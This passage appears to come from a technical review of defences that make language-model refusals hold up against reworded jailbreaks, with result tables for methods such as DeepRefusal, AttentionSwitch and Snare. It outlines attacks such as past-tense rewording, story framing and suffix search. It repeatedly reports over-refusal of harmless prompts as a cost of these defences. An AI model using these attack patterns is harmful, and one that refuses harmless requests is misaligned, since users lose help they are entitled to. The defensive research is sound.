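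They show the increase in over-refusal more clearly than most studies because they varied $p$ on Llama 3. The figures are percentages, and the first row shows results with the harmful openings but without removal of the direction.

| Probability $p$ | GCG | CodeAttack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
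| 0.7 | 2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 49.5 |

Each increase in the setting up to 0.5 made the model much more robust and modestly increased over-refusal. Above 0.5, the attacks had almost stopped working, and further increases only made the model more reluctant to answer harmless prompts. Plain refusal training, with an over-refusal rate of 39.5%, did worse than the chosen setting on all three measures. DeepRefusal also lowered Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, from 6.89 to 5.94.

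### Looking past the wording

A model that restates a request in plain terms before answering could turn an unfamiliar wording into one that it knows how to refuse. This is part of the case for deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains models to reason about a written safety policy. If $z$ and $y$ are the reasoning and answer that a model gives to a prompt $x$ with the policy $s$ in its context, the fine-tuning stage minimises

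$$-\log \pi_\theta(z, y\mid x), \qquad (z,y)\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x, s),$$

so the new model learns the reasons for a refusal along with the refusal, and those reasons may apply to wordings outside the training set.

Results on unseen rewordings are mixed. Rewriting harmful requests in the past tense still jailbroke the o1 models in most cases, though their answers were less specific. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the separation between reasoning and answer works a little like an output filter. The later o3 resisted past-tense requests better, but added training examples could also explain that. The past-tense study did not measure over-refusal in the o1 models.

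Consistency training, the subject of *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, aims at the same result more directly. The model's reply to a plain request becomes the target for a reworded version of it. In a simple form, if $x'$ is a rewording of $x$ and $\pi_0$ the model before training, the loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x'), \qquad y\sim \pi_0(\cdot\mid x).$$

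If the model refuses the plain Moon request but answers a plain question about candle-making, it learns to do the same when each is placed inside a story. In principle, this teaches it to ignore the story, whereas training only on refusals could teach it to refuse any request inside a story.

Consistency training can only spread refusals that the model already gives to plain requests, and it needs pairs of requests that ask for the same thing. A past-tense question is sometimes a reasonable question about history, and training the model to refuse it like the original command would then cause over-refusal. The list of rewordings used in training is also finite, so the training still has to generalise to new ones.

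Wang and colleagues tried to teach the same skill by training models on 72,000 trick questions, most of them unrelated to safety. The questions, which they call cunning data, are derived from a Chinese internet forum. One question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. Wang and colleagues hoped that a model that learned not to be misled by such questions would also recognise a jailbreak despite its innocent wording.

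In their training, as in deliberative alignment, the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. The copy is given a note that explains the trick, while the model being trained answers without it. Training moves the model's token probabilities towards the copy's. Some models then received either the plain safety training described above or SInternal, a stronger method that trains a model to verify safety and then applies reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of replies to WildJailbreak prompts that were unsafe or borderline, then the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that were refused.

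| Training | DeepSeek-R1 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 / 4.8 | 82.0 / 4.0 | 77.0 / 4.0 |
| Trick questions | 72.0 / 4.4 | 64.0 / 2.0 | 47.0 / 2.0 |
| Plain safety training | 83.0 / 7.6 | 74.0 / 7.0 | 65.0 / 6.0 |
| Trick questions, then plain safety training | 73.0 / 8.4 | 53.0 / 9.0 | 41.0 / 8.0 |
| SInternal | 39.7 / 4.5 | 2.3 / 4.4 | 1.5 / 3.6 |
| Trick questions, then SInternal | 27.9 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 3.6 | 4.1 / 2.8 |

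On these prompts, training on trick questions alone reduced unsafe replies more than plain safety training did on every model, and it lowered over-refusal where safety training raised it. Combining the two reduced unsafe replies further on both Qwen models, but not on DeepSeek-R1. SInternal reduced them far more on the Qwen models, with almost no change in over-refusal. But Wang and colleagues describe only the plain safety set as free of jailbreak prompts. SInternal's training data may have included some, so its results are weaker evidence about unseen wordings. On a multi-turn benchmark, 17% to 34% of conversations were still unsafe or borderline with SInternal.

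It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the trick questions. Wang and colleagues did not run the same distillation on ordinary questions, so the benefit could come partly from the training method. About 1% of the trick questions were related to safety, and they did not test the effect of removing these. They ran each setting only once per model.

Judging by their written reasoning, models with plain safety training were hardly any better at working out what a disguised prompt was asking for if they had first seen trick questions. The main difference was that they were about 15 percentage points more likely to start following a safety rule before any harmful planning. The trick questions therefore seem to have helped the models act on a danger they could already recognise more than they helped them see through the disguise.

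Wang and colleagues also derive a bound on how far such training should carry over. They assume that, near a given prompt, the model's representation is a linear function of the prompt's meaning and its surface form. Let $D_\tau$ be the average amount by which a disguise $\tau$ moves that representation while the meaning stays the same. Then

$$D_\tau \le \rho_\tau\left[\frac{\cos\alpha_\tau}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mu}} + L\sin\alpha_\tau\right].$$

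Here $\rho_\tau$ is the size of the change in surface form, and $\alpha_\tau$ is the angle between that change and the kinds of change that varied in training. $\mathcal{E}$ is the model's remaining error on the training questions, $\kappa$ and $\mu$ measure how thoroughly the training varied surface and meaning, and $L$ is the model's sensitivity to changes that the training did not cover. Better training directly tightens the bound if the disguise resembles the training ($\alpha_\tau = 0$), but if the disguise is entirely new ($\alpha_\tau = 90°$), only $L$ remains and the training gives no guarantee. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real model, so we can't use the bound to predict whether trick questions help against a change of tense. The bound does restate the coverage explanation in terms of kinds of rewording instead of individual examples.

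### Narrow training that seems to generalise

Two further methods from 2026 used a narrow set of training inputs and still reduced the success rate of rewriting attacks. If these results hold up, they count against the view that a model resists only attacks that resemble its training data.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave the model's weights unchanged and learn to turn some of its attention heads up or down. The method selects 20% of the heads and multiplies each head's output by a factor

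$$\alpha = \exp\left[\lambda \tanh\left(\frac{\tilde{\mathbf{q}}^{\top}\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right],$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{q}}$ is the head's normalised query (the vector with which it looks for relevant tokens), $d$ is that vector's length in components, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned. With $\lambda = \log 5$, the factor lies between one-fifth and five. The training targets are refusals for harmful prompts and the model's own answers for harmless ones.

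One version used 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones as training data. The five models then rejected an average of 96.4% of harmful prompts across nine types of attack, compared with about 71% without the defence. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 8.6% to 10.3%, and the share of ordinary instructions that got a helpful answer fell from 99.1% to 98.5%.

The 96.4% is limited evidence about rewording because only one of the nine attack types, PAIR, has a model rewrite the request. Six of the others are optimised token strings, one is the plain request, and one consists of handwritten jailbreaks. Most of the test also used fixed prompts. Obidov and colleagues ran a separate test in which GCG and PAIR adapted to the defended model. The table gives the average percentage of prompts rejected across the five models, with training on plain requests only.

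| Attack | No defence | Defended, fixed prompts | Defended, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 95.6 | 88.9 |
| PAIR | 48.9 | 93.8 | 81.5 |

The gain against PAIR can remain large even when the attacker adapts, but it varies widely between models. The rejection rate rose from 47% to 92% on Vicuna 13B, but only from 71% to 78% on Llama 3.1 8B, an increase that could be due to chance with 235 prompts.

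The type of training prompt made surprisingly little difference. Against fixed PAIR prompts, models trained only on GCG strings rejected 92.3%, close to the 93.8% for models trained on plain requests, and models trained only on handwritten jailbreaks rejected the most, at 98.5%. Fifteen examples are hardly enough to teach a model what harm is, so the method more likely strengthens a link the models already had between recognising harm and refusing. This fits the evidence that models often represent a persuasive prompt as harmful and answer it anyway.

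The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data is less informative, because the data had only 30 examples and a normal safety set has thousands. Fine-tuning also led to a 96.1% rejection rate, but on average those models gave a helpful answer to only a quarter of ordinary instructions, so the training had broken them. Obidov and colleagues did not test paraphrases or changes of tense, and only one of their models, Gemma-3 27B, dates from 2025.

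*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that was designed to stop suffix attacks but also gave some protection against fluent ones. It fine-tunes the model so that a search for suffixes drifts towards rare "trap" tokens. A suffix that contains these tokens should either fail or be easy to trace. Against five suffix-search attacks, harmful replies fell to 8.3% of attempts. The paper's main reported figure of 1% excludes successful attacks that could be traced.

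Across three models, PAIR's success fell from 17% to 6% on average. One reason may lie in how two of the training losses combine. Let $\ell(S)$ be the loss on a harmful opening after a random suffix $S$, and $\ell(S')$ the loss after a trap token replaces one of its tokens. The two terms are

$$\max\big(0,\ \ell(S') - \ell(S) + 0.42\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(0,\ 2.0 - \ell(S')\big).$$

Both reach zero only if $\ell(S')$ is at least 2.0 and $\ell(S)$ is at least 2.42. So the model has to make a harmful opening fairly unlikely after any random suffix, with or without a trap. This requirement resembles R2D2's away loss and could make the model more resistant in general.

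The PAIR result, however, is weak evidence of generalisation. Du and colleagues ran PAIR for only three conversations of three rounds, which allowed at most nine tries per request, compared with 90 in the original study. Its success rate on undefended Vicuna was 21%, compared with 88% in the original study. On Qwen2.5 7B the rate fell only from 14% to 10%, a difference of four requests. Du and colleagues also tuned the models on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests used in the main tests, so the models had already been trained on the requests that PAIR rewrote.

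The tests on new requests and rephrased seeds used a suffix attack on Llama 3, which succeeded less than 0.2% of the time. The tests with an attacker who knew about the traps used only GCG on one model. Plain refusal fine-tuning on the same requests served as a control for AutoDAN but not for PAIR, so it is unclear whether the traps contributed to the decline in PAIR's success rate.

The Snare study does not test for over-refusal, the side effect that matters most here. It does report accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning, which changed by between −4.2 and +6.2 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. But a model can keep its knowledge and still refuse many more harmless questions, as Llama 3 did after Distributional Adversarial Training.

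### Comparing the cost in over-refusal

A lower attack success rate shows that refusal generalises better only if over-refusal stays about the same. ReFAT met this standard on Gemma 7B, where it cut PAIR's success rate from 38.4% to 8.8% and reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by only half a percentage point. The past-tense fine-tuning also met it when refusals made up 2% of the data, but most of the further robustness gained with larger shares came with much more over-refusal.

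Over-refusal figures from different studies are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. Without extra training, Llama 3 8B answered 97.2% of harmless XSTest prompts in a study by Yu and colleagues, but 66% in Hu and colleagues' study of Distributional Adversarial Training. Continuous adversarial training lowered this rate by less than one point in the first study and by 20 points in the second. The two studies used different judges and different parts of the benchmark.

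The training data may matter even more. Yu and colleagues put 150 XSTest prompts into ReFAT's training set and tested on 100 others. Xie and colleagues likewise trained DeepRefusal on 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench and tested it on other prompts from the same benchmarks. Both benchmarks rely heavily on alarming words in harmless questions, and a model can learn to answer questions in that style while still refusing other harmless requests. The low over-refusal rates for ReFAT and DeepRefusal may therefore not hold for harmless requests unlike those in the benchmarks.

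A stricter test would put harmless requests into the same form as the attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* comes closest, because its benchmark includes harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. For past-tense attacks, that would mean asking harmless questions about the past. The past-tense experiment didn't include such questions, so it is unknown whether the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo would still explain how a famous historical fraud worked.
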